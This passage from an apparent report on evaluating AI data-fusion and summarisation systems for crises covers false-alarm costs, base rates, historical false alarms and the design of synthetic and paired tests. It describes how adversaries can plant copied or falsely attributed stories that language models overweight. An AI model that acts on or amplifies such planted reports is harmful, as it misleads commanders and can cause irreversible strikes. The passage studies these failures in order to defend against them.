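The probability of an attack rises from 1% to about 1.8%, instead of 45%. Four outlets are so unlikely to report the same attack independently that planting becomes the likelier explanation, even if its initial probability is small. Real outlets report major attacks more reliably than this example assumes, so the effect would be weaker for a large explosion than for an obscure claim about a cargo.

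Forged documents can produce the same effect inside an intelligence service. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign service gave the CIA three reports about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. According to the WMD Commission, the CIA later concluded that all three were based on forgeries and withdrew them. The forgeries contained obvious mistakes, such as a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the documents as fakes immediately, but the CIA took months to examine them after they reached the US embassy in Rome. Reading the originals exposed the forgery better than comparing the three reports with one another could have.

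One defence against copied lies is to group reports that depend on the same source and show the model only the earliest from each group. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* tested this by inserting true and false claims into real news articles.

| How the false claim spread | Accepted by phi4 with all reports | Accepted with one report per group |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% |
| Rewrites by a language model | 67% | 14% |
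| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Two outlets that coordinate without copying | 62% | 61% |

The defence lowered phi4's acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points and Llama's by 10. The result for reprints is too favourable, because the researchers chose those articles with the same software that then grouped them. The rewrites did not have this problem.

The last row shows the most serious problem for intelligence work. The coordinating outlets did not copy each other, so the software usually treated them as independent. A rule that accepted any claim from two separate groups let through 99% of these lies. Requiring two sources therefore offers little protection against an adversary who can plant the same lie in two outlets.

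Someone who plants a false story can also invent its source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes the weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing shows that the source is genuine. A false story that begins "Police said" could gain influence even if the police said nothing. A fusion system should look for the original police statement and for evidence the planter is unlikely to control, such as hospital admissions or a satellite image of the depot.

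## What a false alarm costs and how many are tolerable

A news digest that gets one event in twenty wrong may still be worth reading. The argument that precision must be far higher in a crisis has four premises: acting on a false event can do irreversible harm, the most serious events are rare, the system examines many candidate events, and reviewers have little time. Each premise holds only in some situations. The precision a commander needs also depends on how much harm missing a real event would do.

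### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a reported event is real. Let *F* be the cost of acting if it isn't, and *M* the cost of failing to act if it is. On average, acting costs (1 − *p*)*F* and not acting costs *pM*, so acting is cheaper when:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm is nine times worse than a miss, the threshold is 90%, and the commander can tolerate at most one false alarm for every nine real alarms. If a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, and the commander can tolerate up to nine false alarms for each real one.

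A crisis therefore doesn't always require high precision. In Karsa, sending an ambulance to South Dock on a doubtful report might waste a trip, but someone might die if none is sent. Firing on whoever supposedly launched the drone requires stronger evidence, because a mistake could start a war. The same report can be reliable enough to justify sending an ambulance but not firing a missile, so each action needs its own threshold.

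People will disagree about how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, since they have to weigh, for example, wrongly boarding a foreign ship against letting weapons parts through. If a false alarm is 18 times worse than a miss instead of nine times, the threshold rises only from 90% to about 95%, but the tolerable number of false alarms halves.

The formula applies to one report at a time, while precision is an average over everything the system flags. A system with 90% precision may flag some events that are 99% likely and others that are 60% likely, and a commander with a 90% threshold should act only on those above 90%. Precision is a substitute for these probabilities when the system doesn't provide them or they are badly calibrated.

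### Why most alarms about rare events are false

The base rate is how often the event of interest really occurs among all the candidates. Suppose a system examines 1,000 candidates a day, of which one is a real attack. It catches 95% of real attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other candidates. On an average day it flags 0.95 real attacks and 9.99 false ones:

Precision = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 9.99) ≈ 9%

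About ten in every eleven alarms are false, although a vendor could truthfully advertise that the system classifies 99% of candidates correctly. To reach 90% precision while still catching 95% of real attacks, the system would need a false-positive rate *f* that satisfies:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 999*f*) = 0.9

This gives a rate of about 1 in 9,500, or one false alarm every nine or ten days. Proving that a system has such a low rate takes a great many trials.

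This example depends on real attacks being rare. With the same two error rates, precision rises quickly as attacks become more common.

| Real attacks among 1,000 candidates | Real attacks flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 9.99 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 100 | 95 | 9 | 91% |

The same software could therefore look poor in peacetime and good in a war. But its false-positive rate would probably also rise in a war, because the sky and the feeds would contain more things that resemble attacks.

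Examining more candidates lowers precision only if the extra candidates contain a smaller share of real events. A system that examines 10,000 candidates, ten of them real, has the same 9% precision as before, but reviewers now face 100 false alarms a day. If still only one of the 10,000 is a real attack, precision drops below 1%. This could happen if a developer adds feeds that are mostly rumours.

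Suppose a second check has the same error rates as the system and makes its mistakes independently. If an alarm has to pass both, the false-positive rate falls to 1 in 10,000 and precision rises from 9% to 90%, while the share of real attacks caught falls only from 95% to 90%. This improvement depends on the mistakes being independent, and past false alarms show how easily that assumption can fail.

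### What stopped past false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), data from software that simulated an attack had somehow reached the live display. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command American forces in a nuclear war, without him on board.

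National security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was told by phone that 250 missiles were on their way, then that there were 2,200. In former CIA director Robert Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. NORAD needed eight minutes to conclude that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

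The same kind of check worked in June 1980, when a NORAD computer, apparently because of a faulty 46-cent chip, reported that submarines had launched 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, but commanders called off further action because the missile sensors showed nothing unusual. The fault in the computer could not affect the sensors, so their evidence was independent.

Soviet officers had weaker evidence on 26 September 1983, when early-warning satellites reported five missiles coming from the United States. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, checked other satellites in the same network, and they agreed. But satellites of one design can share a weakness, and later assessments attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting on the infrared sensors. Bad weather prevented a visual check. Petrov put the odds of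 a real attack at 50/50. He reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because no radar data supported it and partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles.

Petrov also distrusted the satellites because the system had a history of failures. His distrust helped him here, but it could have delayed a genuine warning.

Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that they took for an American reconnaissance plane, killing all 269 people on board. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights on the aircraft, but the controllers did not reconsider. The premise about irreversible harm is true of this case but less true of the NORAD alarms, where the aircraft could return to base, although each alert risked a response from Soviet commanders.

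A public warning is also hard to take back. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that the message resulted from a drill. The recording for the drill included both "exercise, exercise, exercise" and "this is not a drill". The officer at the terminal said he had heard only the second phrase, while his colleagues understood that it was an exercise.

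No rule required a second person to approve the alert, so it went out despite what his colleagues knew. The software prompted him to confirm, but it showed the same prompt before a test. His account remains uncertain because he refused to speak to investigators. According to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the agency's director told the governor within two minutes that the alert was false, but the public waited 13 minutes for an official denial on social media and 38 for a correction through the alert system.

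The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The crew mistook the jet for a cruise missile during a real attack by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group, so hostile missiles were not rare that night. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the system for identifying friendly aircraft was not working, and the sailors on duty didn't know. The crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

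The Navy's investigation found the decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available". The cruiser was responsible for defending the whole carrier group, so a missed missile could have killed many more people than a false alarm. That is a reason to set a lower threshold for shooting, but it also makes a working identification system more important. A check that fails unnoticed is worse than no check, because people keep relying on it.

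These cases can't show how often people stop false alarms, because an alarm that someone dismisses immediately seldom leaves a public record.

### The school on the target list

The most serious recent case is the American strike on the Iranian girls' school in Minab on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so explanations of the strike come mainly from unnamed officials.

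According to The Decoder, the missed note dates from 2019, when an analyst flagged changes at the site in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. The article's headline describes a note "saying one was a school", but the text doesn't say that the analyst identified a school. Senator Kaine's (2026) letter to the defense secretary also describes concerns about whether the building was still part of a military base. Linking the tool to the database might therefore have given commanders only a question about the building, which somebody would still have had to answer.

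The answer was not hard to find in commercial satellite images from 2018, which showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. Two sources also told Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders had bypassed, for the sake of "expediency", database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date.

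None of this shows that AI chose the school. The military used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven as an AI-powered data-fusion program. But Kaine refers to "preselected lists" and writes that the military kept revalidating the school as a target after 2019. The clearer link to AI is that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent data, but its maker, Palantir, told reporters that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

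The case also complicates the premise that reviewers have little time, because when a target doesn't move, a shortage of time on the day is partly the result of earlier choices. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review each one, but the military had had years to correct this record.

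The missed note was a recall error, but it led to a false positive on the target list. Filtering out doubtful notes to make a system report less could therefore cause more false alarms, because some of those notes are reasons not to act.

### What a missed warning costs

Israel made the opposite mistake in 1973. The Agranat Commission, its official inquiry into the surprise attack by Egypt and Syria that October, found that military intelligence had received many warning signs. Its senior officers had explained them away because they believed that Egypt would not attack without better long-range aircraft and that Syria would not attack alone. A junior officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, had written that an Egyptian exercise might be cover for an assault, but his superior did not pass the report on. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war. Earlier warning would have given the army more time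 to call up reservists, though it would not have saved all of those soldiers.

A false alarm contributed to that failure. In the spring of 1973 Israel raised its readiness at considerable expense, against the advice of its head of military intelligence, and no attack came. This gave him more credibility when he again judged war unlikely that autumn. But that judgment was not enough to justify waiting. If a surprise attack is 20 times as damaging as a needless mobilisation, the probability of attack needed to justify mobilising is below 5%.

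Withholding weak reports also prevents anyone from combining them. In the example of four outlets reporting an attack, the probability was about 3% given one report and 45% given four independent reports together. A system that discarded everything below 10% as it arrived would have discarded all four. The system should combine related reports before it applies a threshold, and keep discarded reports where an analyst can search them.

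Reviewers may start to ignore frequent alarms, which is sometimes a reason to report less and weakens the case for a highly sensitive system. After the 1979 alarm, the State Department adviser Marshall Shulman wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that there was a "complacency" about handling them that disturbed him. Suppose reviewers of the system with ten false alarms a day start ignoring half of all its alarms. If they can't tell which are real, the share of real attacks that gets a response falls from 95% to 47.5%. They might respond to more real attacks with a less sensitive system that they took seriously. Reviewers who trust a system too much, on the other hand, let its false alarms through.

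### Scores that include the costs

F1 takes no account of what each kind of error costs. A cost-weighted score does:

Total cost = *F* × false alarms + *M* × missed events

Here are three invented systems that each monitor the same 100 real attacks. The costs assume that a commander acts on every alarm.

| | Eager system | Cautious system | Silent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks reported | 90 | 72 | 0 |
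| Real attacks missed | 10 | 28 | 100 |
| False alarms | 35 | 8 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Cost if a false alarm counts 9 and a miss 1 | 325 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost if a false alarm counts 1 and a miss 9 | 125 | 260 | 900 |

The eager and cautious systems have the same F1, but the cautious one does less than a third as much harm when false alarms are the greater danger and about twice as much when misses are. The silent system has the worst possible F1, yet when a false alarm counts nine times as much as a miss, it does as well as the cautious system and much better than the eager one. It matches the cautious system because that system's precision is exactly 90%, the threshold for that ratio, so the benefit of its correct alarms equals the harm from its false ones.

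Buyers can use this score without agreeing on exactly how much harm each error does. The cautious system does less harm overall than the eager one whenever a false alarm does more than two-thirds as much harm as a miss. A commander and a civil defence official could therefore choose between the systems by agreeing only on whether a false alarm exceeds that threshold. They should weigh errors separately for each kind of event, since a false report of a missile attack and a false report of a road closure do very different amounts of harm.

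Average faithfulness leaves out even more than F1 does, because it counts an invented attack the same as a wrong date. It can also be perfect when the alarm is false. In 1979, NORAD's display faithfully showed the data it received, but the data came from a simulation. Eliminating every hallucination would not be enough to achieve a false-positive rate of 1 in 9,500, because some false alarms come from the feeds.

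Nobody can calculate the harm from false alarms without finding out afterwards which alarms were real. After the school strike, analysts completed the first two stages of a standard damage assessment within a week. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered the third and most thorough stage by early July, although a US official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace it. An organisation that restricts such findings can't measure its false-positive rate, and the developers of its software can't learn from the errors.

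### Reporting an event as unconfirmed

A system can report an event as unconfirmed instead of raising an alarm or staying silent. The reader can then take the time to check the report before deciding whether to act, as Brzezinski did in 1979 when he waited for confirmation before calling the president.

Let *K* be the cost of a check and *D* the extra harm from the delay if the event is real. Assume that the check always gives the right answer. On average, checking first costs *K* + *pD*. It is cheaper than ignoring the report when:

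*p* > *K* ÷ (*M* − *D*)

It is cheaper than acting at once when:

*p* < (*F* − *K*) ÷ (*F* + *D*)

Suppose a miss does 100 units of harm, a false alarm 900 and a check 5. If the delay from checking does no harm, the reader should check any report whose probability of being true is between 5% and about 99%. If the delay does half as much harm as a miss, the range narrows to between 10% and 94%. An alarm from the system with 9% precision is worth checking only in the first case.

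If waiting is as harmful as missing the event, checking a report is never better than ignoring it. This may be true for a ship with seconds to stop a missile, but it wasn't true for the school, because the building would stay in place while someone checked the report.

Checks also take staff time. The same system raises about 11 alarms a day, and checking them at 20 minutes each would take one person more than three and a half hours. Real checks are also sometimes wrong, and a check that relies on the same flawed source as the alarm only adds delay.

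To be useful, an unconfirmed report has to include more than the label "unconfirmed". In Karsa it could read: "Unconfirmed: a wire service citing local media reported a possible drone strike. A ministry denies any attack. Police logged a blast at North Depot, cause unknown. Photographs of the depot could help settle the question." A reader then knows where the claim came from and what to look for. The organisation also needs a rule about which actions an unconfirmed report can justify. The rule might allow sending someone to look or moving people away from the port, but not firing a weapon.

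The label can disappear when another analyst or model rewrites the report, so software should store it as a separate field attached to the event and record who received the report, so that a correction can reach all of them. Hawaii's agency cancelled its false alert after five minutes, but this only stopped the message from going out again. It did not remove the warning from people's phones or send an all-clear. The agency has since written a correction template and required two officers to approve every alert.

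## Building tests whose right answers are known

Establishing which alarms were false can take months after a real crisis, and sometimes nobody manages it. A developer who wants to measure error rates before a crisis therefore needs test material whose correct answers are already known.

The answer key should have one list of the events that happened, for scoring factual truth, and another of what each feed reported, right or wrong, for scoring faithfulness. The test material also has to give the system chances to fail, such as two separate fires that it might merge into one and quiet days on which it might raise a false alarm.

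### Replays, synthetic feeds and inserted reports

An evaluator can replay archived feeds from a past crisis, write synthetic feeds from an invented list of events, or insert false and duplicate reports into real feeds.

In a replay, the evaluator cuts the feeds off at each hour, so the account for 14:00 draws only on what had arrived by then. Because the rumours, delays and corrections are real, a replay is a good measure of how well a system handles messy language and how long an error stays in its account.

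However, an archive can include information that became known only later. *CrisisFACTS* (McCreadie and Buntain, 2023) describes a disaster test whose feeds leave out Wikipedia, because its editors write about a crisis afterwards with information that nobody had at the time. News sites can cause the same problem less visibly, because they often update an article at the same address. A page that a researcher downloads a year later may therefore contain facts newer than its date.

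The language model's training data may also include how the crisis ended, which can raise or lower its score. In a replay of the false missile alert in Hawaii, a model trained on accounts of it could call the alert unconfirmed and appear cautious, yet pass on the next false alert as fact. In a replay of Hurricane Florence, which struck the American east coast in 2018, a model might report the landfall hours before any feed did. That would be a fabricated event even though the landfall did happen.

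Asking the model about the crisis without showing it the feeds will expose obvious memories, but a model that fails to answer may still be biased towards the real outcome. A stronger check is to edit the feeds so that the outcome changes. If the hurricane turns away from land in the edited feeds but the summary still reports a landfall, the model took the landfall from memory.

The surest way to prevent a model from having already read about the test events is to use events that happened after its training ended. TREC (2016) went further and tested systems live. Each team had to keep its software running on a stream of tweets throughout the evaluation period, and could not use future evidence such as the next day's word statistics. No model can have read about the outcomes before a live test, but the organisers can't choose what happens, and newer models may learn about the events once they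 are over.

Synthetic feeds avoid this problem because their events are invented. *Creating realistic, scenario-based synthetic data for test and evaluation* (2008) describes four years of such work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which built data containing invented threats to test analysts' software. The evaluator knows every event and the origin of every report, and so can calculate both precision and recall with confidence. However, the test covers only the kinds of confusion its writers thought of.

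Insertion tests have a precedent in computer security. A patent by Stathakopoulos and McClintock, *Testing security incident response through automated injection of known indicators of compromise*, describes adding known signs of an intrusion to an organisation's real event data to see how the organisation responds. Someone evaluating a fusion system could insert a false report of an explosion, or nine copies of a genuine report, and run the system with and without the addition. The summary should either attribute the false claim to its source or omit it, and it should be no more certain with the copies than without them.

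The evaluator knows the truth only about what she inserted into the feeds, so this test can't give precision or recall for the whole account. It can also overstate the system's performance. An invented explosion produces no traffic jam, hospital admissions or complaints from neighbours, so a system may reject it more easily than a well-planned deception. The test should run on a copy of the feeds, and nobody who could act on the results should receive them, because the test could otherwise cause a false alarm like NORAD's in 1979.

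### What the public tests reward

CrisisFACTS, which ran at TREC in 2022 and 2023, is the nearest public equivalent to a replay for fusion systems. It combined Twitter, Reddit, Facebook and news, and systems had to produce a daily list of the facts that emergency responders would need. The first edition covered four wildfires, three hurricanes and a flood in the United States. *DQNC2S* (Rege Cambrin, Cagliero and Garza, 2024) lists the number of texts per event, which ranges from about 25,000 for the Cranston wildfire to 180,286 for Hurricane Florence, apparently without the Facebook posts. The second edition added ten events, including the Beirut port explosion.

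In 2022 assessors compiled a list of facts for each day, and the main score was recall:

Comprehensiveness = listed facts that the summary covers ÷ all listed facts

The best systems reached 20% to 21%. A separate ratio measured how often a summary repeated itself. The assessors worked from Wikipedia and news articles and usually dated each fact by when the event happened. A system could therefore lose credit because its Monday summary omitted a fact that no feed reported until Tuesday. An hourly replay needs a list that dates each fact by when it first appeared in the feeds.

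Buntain, Horne and colleagues (2023), in *CrisisFACTS 2023*, describe a different method for the second edition. The organisers pooled the statements that the competing systems had produced, removed likely duplicates, and had assessors label the rest. A useful fact earned 1 point and a redundant one 0.5. A poorly expressed fact earned nothing, and neither did one that a previous day's summary had already covered. The two scores were:

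Comprehensiveness = points for the facts a system covers ÷ number of facts worth any points

Redundancy = points for the facts a system covers ÷ number of facts it covers

A high redundancy score is good, despite the name. The score works like precision, but it measures usefulness instead of truth. Assessors have no label for false statements, and the instructions that Buntain and colleagues describe don't include checking statements against the feeds. A convincing invention could therefore earn a full point and join the list that every other system had to cover. If that list has nine true, useful facts and one invention, a system that reports only the nine facts gets 90% for comprehensiveness, while the system that also reported its own invention gets 100%.

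There is some evidence of such inventions. In *Multi-Query Focused Disaster Summarization via Instruction-Based Prompting*, Seeberger and Riedhammer (2024) checked 59 facts that their own entry generated with Llama 2, a model that is now very old. About 8% were wrong, 39% lacked a relevant citation and 12% cited the wrong document. This entry had the second-highest combined score of the 18 runs in the official results. Systems that wrote their own sentences also outscored those that copied sentences from the feeds, so the test favoured systems that are more likely to invent something.

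CrisisFACTS also provides almost no information about quiet days. The first edition's scores covered only the 31 of 65 released days that had at least ten known facts. In the second, assessors found no useful or redundant facts on three days, and all three are missing from the table of daily scores, presumably because calculating comprehensiveness would require dividing by zero. Systems had still produced statements for those days, and assessors marked 58 facts as poor. An evaluator interested in false alarms would want to know what was in those statements.

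*CrisisLTLSum* (Rajaby Faghihi, Alhafni and colleagues, 2022) presents 1,000 timelines of local incidents on Twitter, including 423 about wildfires, 287 about traffic, 155 about local fires and 109 about storms. Software grouped tweets by place, names and hashtags. Paid annotators then read each group in order and kept a tweet only if it concerned the same event as the first one, gave facts and added new information. They kept 4,303 of 10,610 tweets and gave a reason for each one they rejected.

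Those reasons make the dataset useful for studying merged events, because some of the rejected tweets describe another incident similar enough that the software confused the two. But the researchers chose groups with enough tweets to show a crisis developing, which probably excludes many false alarms that nobody mentioned again. "Gives facts" also doesn't mean the facts are true.

Neither test measures how a system handles sources that contradict each other. The purpose of AIDA, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was to deal with such conflicts. DARPA's *Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives* warns that combining separate analyses can produce "a single apparent consensus view that does not reflect a true consensus". AIDA's software was meant to produce several rival hypotheses, each with a measure of confidence.

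*A Study in Contradiction* (Tracey, Bies and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of 13,335 web documents in English, Russian and Ukrainian. Many of them cover six disputed topics from the 2014–2015 conflict in Ukraine, such as who started the shooting at the Maidan protests in Kyiv. Annotators marked events as "not" if the source denied them and "hedged" if the source was unsure. For each topic, experts wrote the accounts they expected to find and the events each account required. Assessors then judged whether a system's hypothesis covered those events and whether it contradicted itself.

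A system could therefore do well by laying out each side's story, which is what a reader needs when nobody knows the truth, but the test doesn't show whether the system can tell which story is false. The last phase moved to the COVID-19 pandemic. According to NIST's *TAC Streaming Multimedia KBP for AIDA Phase 3 Evaluation Plan V1.4* (2022), the organisers judged the combined output only at the end of the stream, so an error the system corrected before then would not have counted.

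| Test | Deception | Quiet days | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrisisFACTS | No label for false reports | Excluded from the scores | No score |
| CrisisLTLSum | No label for false reports | None | No label |
| AIDA, first phase | Rival accounts, but no verdict on who is lying | None; experts chose topics for their conflicts | Hedged or not, without degrees |

All three use public material. An agency that wants to test a system on classified reports could write synthetic intercepts in its own formats without exposing a real source.

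Later programmes have come closer to the problem. DARPA's KAIROS tested whether software could recognise the steps of a complex event and predict what came next. ISLRN's *KAIROS Phase 1 Evaluation Source Data, Annotation, Assessment* describes the programme's evaluation data, which include the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting, an event covered in any current model's training data. DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips* reports on REASON, a programme to help analysts strengthen the evidence and reasoning in their reports. It belongs to IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies. IARPA's *BENGAL*, a two-year effort that began in 2026, is the most relevant of these programmes. It covers hallucination and poisoned sources, and Los Alamos National Laboratory is its testing partner.

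### A test in seven steps

A developer could fill many of these gaps with synthetic feeds. The numbers in this design are invented, and the setting is again Karsa.

1. Write the event list. It covers 30 days and contains 60 events, spread over 20 of the days. For each event, give the type, the participants and their roles, the place, the time, and when each feed could first have learned of it. List false rumours separately, with the person who started each one.
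2. Generate the reports. Attach hidden fields to each one that record its event, its origin, its certainty and any earlier report it replaces. Give every feed a known reliability. The police log might get two details in 100 wrong and a social media user 30, and the list of reports should include each mistake.
3. Add 20 pairs of incidents that are easy to confuse, such as fires at two depots on the same evening, or two harbour officials with the same surname.
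4. Fill the ten quiet days with ordinary traffic. Include a port security drill, an article on the anniversary of an old attack and a reposted video of a past fire. Empty feeds would be too easy.
5. Run the system hour by hour with web search switched off, and save every account. Repeat the whole run several times, because a model's output can vary.
6. Match the events in each account to the list by type, place and time. Leave out details that the test will score, such as the number of injured. If a match required the right number, an account that gave five injured instead of three would count as both a missed event and a fabricated one. Let one entry match several listed events, since that is how a merge shows up.
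7. Score each error type separately, and divide by the number of chances the system had to make that error.

A language model can write the reports in the second step, but a person has to check them. Belem and colleagues found that models often change the certainty of what they rewrite, so a report that should say "possible drone strike" may say "drone strike" instead. The answer list would then be wrong, and the evaluator would blame the fusion system for the generator's mistake. RAND's *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* describes a similar division of labour, in which experts and AI together produced claims to check against research reports. The generator should also come from a different model family than the system under test, because text in the system's own style might be unusually easy for it to process.

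The last step could produce results like these:

| Error | Times it happened | Chances | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated event | 2 | 58 events in the accounts | 3% |
| Merged event | 6 | 20 confusable pairs | 30% |
| Split event | 4 | 40 events that several feeds reported | 10% |
| Certainty inflation | 18 | 45 hedged reports | 40% |
| Omitted denial | 5 | 10 denials | 50% |
| False alarm on a quiet day | 1 | 10 quiet days | 10% |

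If the same accounts contained 600 atomic claims and each of the six merges made one claim false, a claim-level score would fall by only one percentage point. But the system merged six of the 20 confusable pairs, so it fails about 30% of the time when two incidents look alike, though this figure is rough because there are so few pairs.

The developer should write new lists for each round of testing and keep them private. Once a test is public, later models may have trained on its answers.

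### Changing one fact at a time

Some of the most informative tests come in pairs that differ in only one fact. In one version of the Karsa feeds, the hospital reports three people injured in a separate fire at South Dock. In the other, it reports them injured in the fire at North Depot. A correct account describes two fires in the first case and one in the second. Here is how four kinds of system would score on many such pairs:

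| System | Right when there are two fires | Right when there is one | Average | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always merges | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always separates | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Usually notices the difference | 90% | 90% | 90% | 80–90% |

The average can't distinguish a system with a fixed habit from one that guesses, but the share of pairs it gets entirely right can.

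Pairs also help a developer find the cause of an error. Two different stories vary in length, vocabulary and difficulty, so a worse score on one could have many causes. The two versions in a pair differ in only one fact, so any difference between their summaries comes from that fact or from chance. Running each version ten times shows how much the summaries vary by chance.

The same method works for other errors. An evaluator can delete "possible" from the wire report, remove the ministry's denial, or have the social media user see the fire herself instead of repeating the local news. Each change should alter the account in a predictable way. Other changes, such as reordering the feeds, should not change the reported events.

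A pair is useful only if its writer also changes everything that depends on the altered fact. If one fire becomes two, the fire brigade's log needs a second callout. Otherwise the feeds contradict each other, and the test measures how the system handles contradictions.

### Five, 20 and 80 feeds

Running the same month with 5, 20 and 80 feeds would show whether errors grow with the number of sources. There is reason to expect that they will. Suppose each feed carries ten reports a day, and the software compares every pair of reports and wrongly links one pair in 10,000.

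| Feeds | Reports a day | Pairs of reports | False links a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 1,225 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 200 | 19,900 | 2 |
| 80 | 800 | 319,600 | 32 |

Sixteen times as many feeds would then produce about 260 times as many false links. A system that compares reports only when they are close in place and time should produce far fewer, and the test would measure the difference.

To make the comparison fair, the larger sets should include the original five feeds, and the evaluator should score only events that those five report. The limit on the account's length should also stay the same, since a longer account has more statements that can be wrong.

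The effect of adding feeds will depend on what they carry. Independent reports could expose mistakes and make the summary more accurate. Copies test whether the system counts original sources correctly, and unrelated news tests whether it can ignore what doesn't matter. An evaluator should test each kind separately before mixing them. In the first edition of CrisisFACTS, Twitter contained 66% of the facts that assessors matched, news 54%, Reddit 13% and Facebook 3%. Reddit and Facebook mostly repeated what was on Twitter and in the news, so a realistic mixture would include a lot of repetition.

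The evaluator should count omissions as well as false statements, since omissions were what increased when Belem and colleagues gave most models more documents.

### Are synthetic feeds too clean?

A system that does well on synthetic feeds may still fail on real ones, which contain more slang, gaps and irrelevant material. Computer security researchers have the same problem with artificial activity logs. Cisco Talos' *Introducing EvidenceForge* criticises existing generators for producing each event independently, whereas one real event leaves traces in many places. Using real logs instead raises privacy problems, and heavy anonymising can make them unrecognisable. Glasser (2013) had to choose which aspects of reality to imitate in synthetic data about insider threats.

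Writing reports from a shared event list addresses the first criticism, because one blast can then produce a police log, a hospital report and several confused posts. To address the other criticisms, a developer can compare the synthetic feeds with real ones, measuring how long reports take to arrive, how often they contradict one another and how many are useless. In *CrisisLTLSum*, annotators rejected 59% of tweets even after software had grouped them by event, so synthetic social media in which every post is relevant would be far too clean. The developer can also compare repetition in the synthetic feeds with the share of near-copies that *Copies Are Not Confirmations* found among news articles.

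Analysts can also try to pick out the synthetic reports from a mix of real and synthetic ones. If they are right only half the time, the synthetic reports look real to people, but software may still find clues that people miss. For example, every synthetic report might give the depot's full name, which would make it easier to match reports than it is in real life.

Experiments can partly settle Glasser's problem of what to imitate. The developer adds one kind of mess at a time, such as misspellings or missing place names, and measures the errors again. If misspellings double the number of split events, the test needs a realistic number of them. If they make no difference, she can work on something else.

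Finally, she can run several systems on both the synthetic feeds and a small, hand-labelled replay of a recent crisis. If the systems rank in the same order and make the same kinds of error on both, the synthetic test is a reasonable way to choose between them. The error rates may still differ, so she should not promise a commander that the synthetic rates will hold on real feeds. If the ranking changes, she should look for what the real feeds contain that the synthetic ones lack, and add it to the synthetic feeds.

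## Deciding whether a system is ready for a crisis

If a fusion system processes a month of synthetic feeds without inventing an attack, that result is more reassuring the more chances the system had to invent one.

Let *p* be the true error rate and *n* the number of independent trials. The chance of a run with no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean run leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

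(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Its result is slightly too high for very small tests, so the first row uses the exact equation.

| Trials without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Ten quiet days without a false alarm can't rule out that a system raises one every four days on average. Showing that the false-alarm rate is as low as a commander needs, say about 1 in 10,000, requires a test of 30,000 trials with no false alarms, or about 47,000 with one.

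A system also has to be much better than the limit to pass such a test reliably. One that errs once in 20,000 trials has half the allowed error rate, but only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error. To pass nine times in ten, it would have to err about once in 285,000 trials. Developers will be tempted to try again after a failure, and repeated attempts make a pass weaker evidence. A system with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts, so the evaluator should report every attempt.

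### Why one crisis is not thousands of trials

The rule of three assumes that the result of one trial doesn't affect the chances in the next. Reports from one crisis break this assumption because they share place names, sources and rumours. If the software confuses Karsa's two depots in one report, it will probably confuse them in fifty. A thousand reports about the depots may likewise all pass just because the software can tell the two apart.

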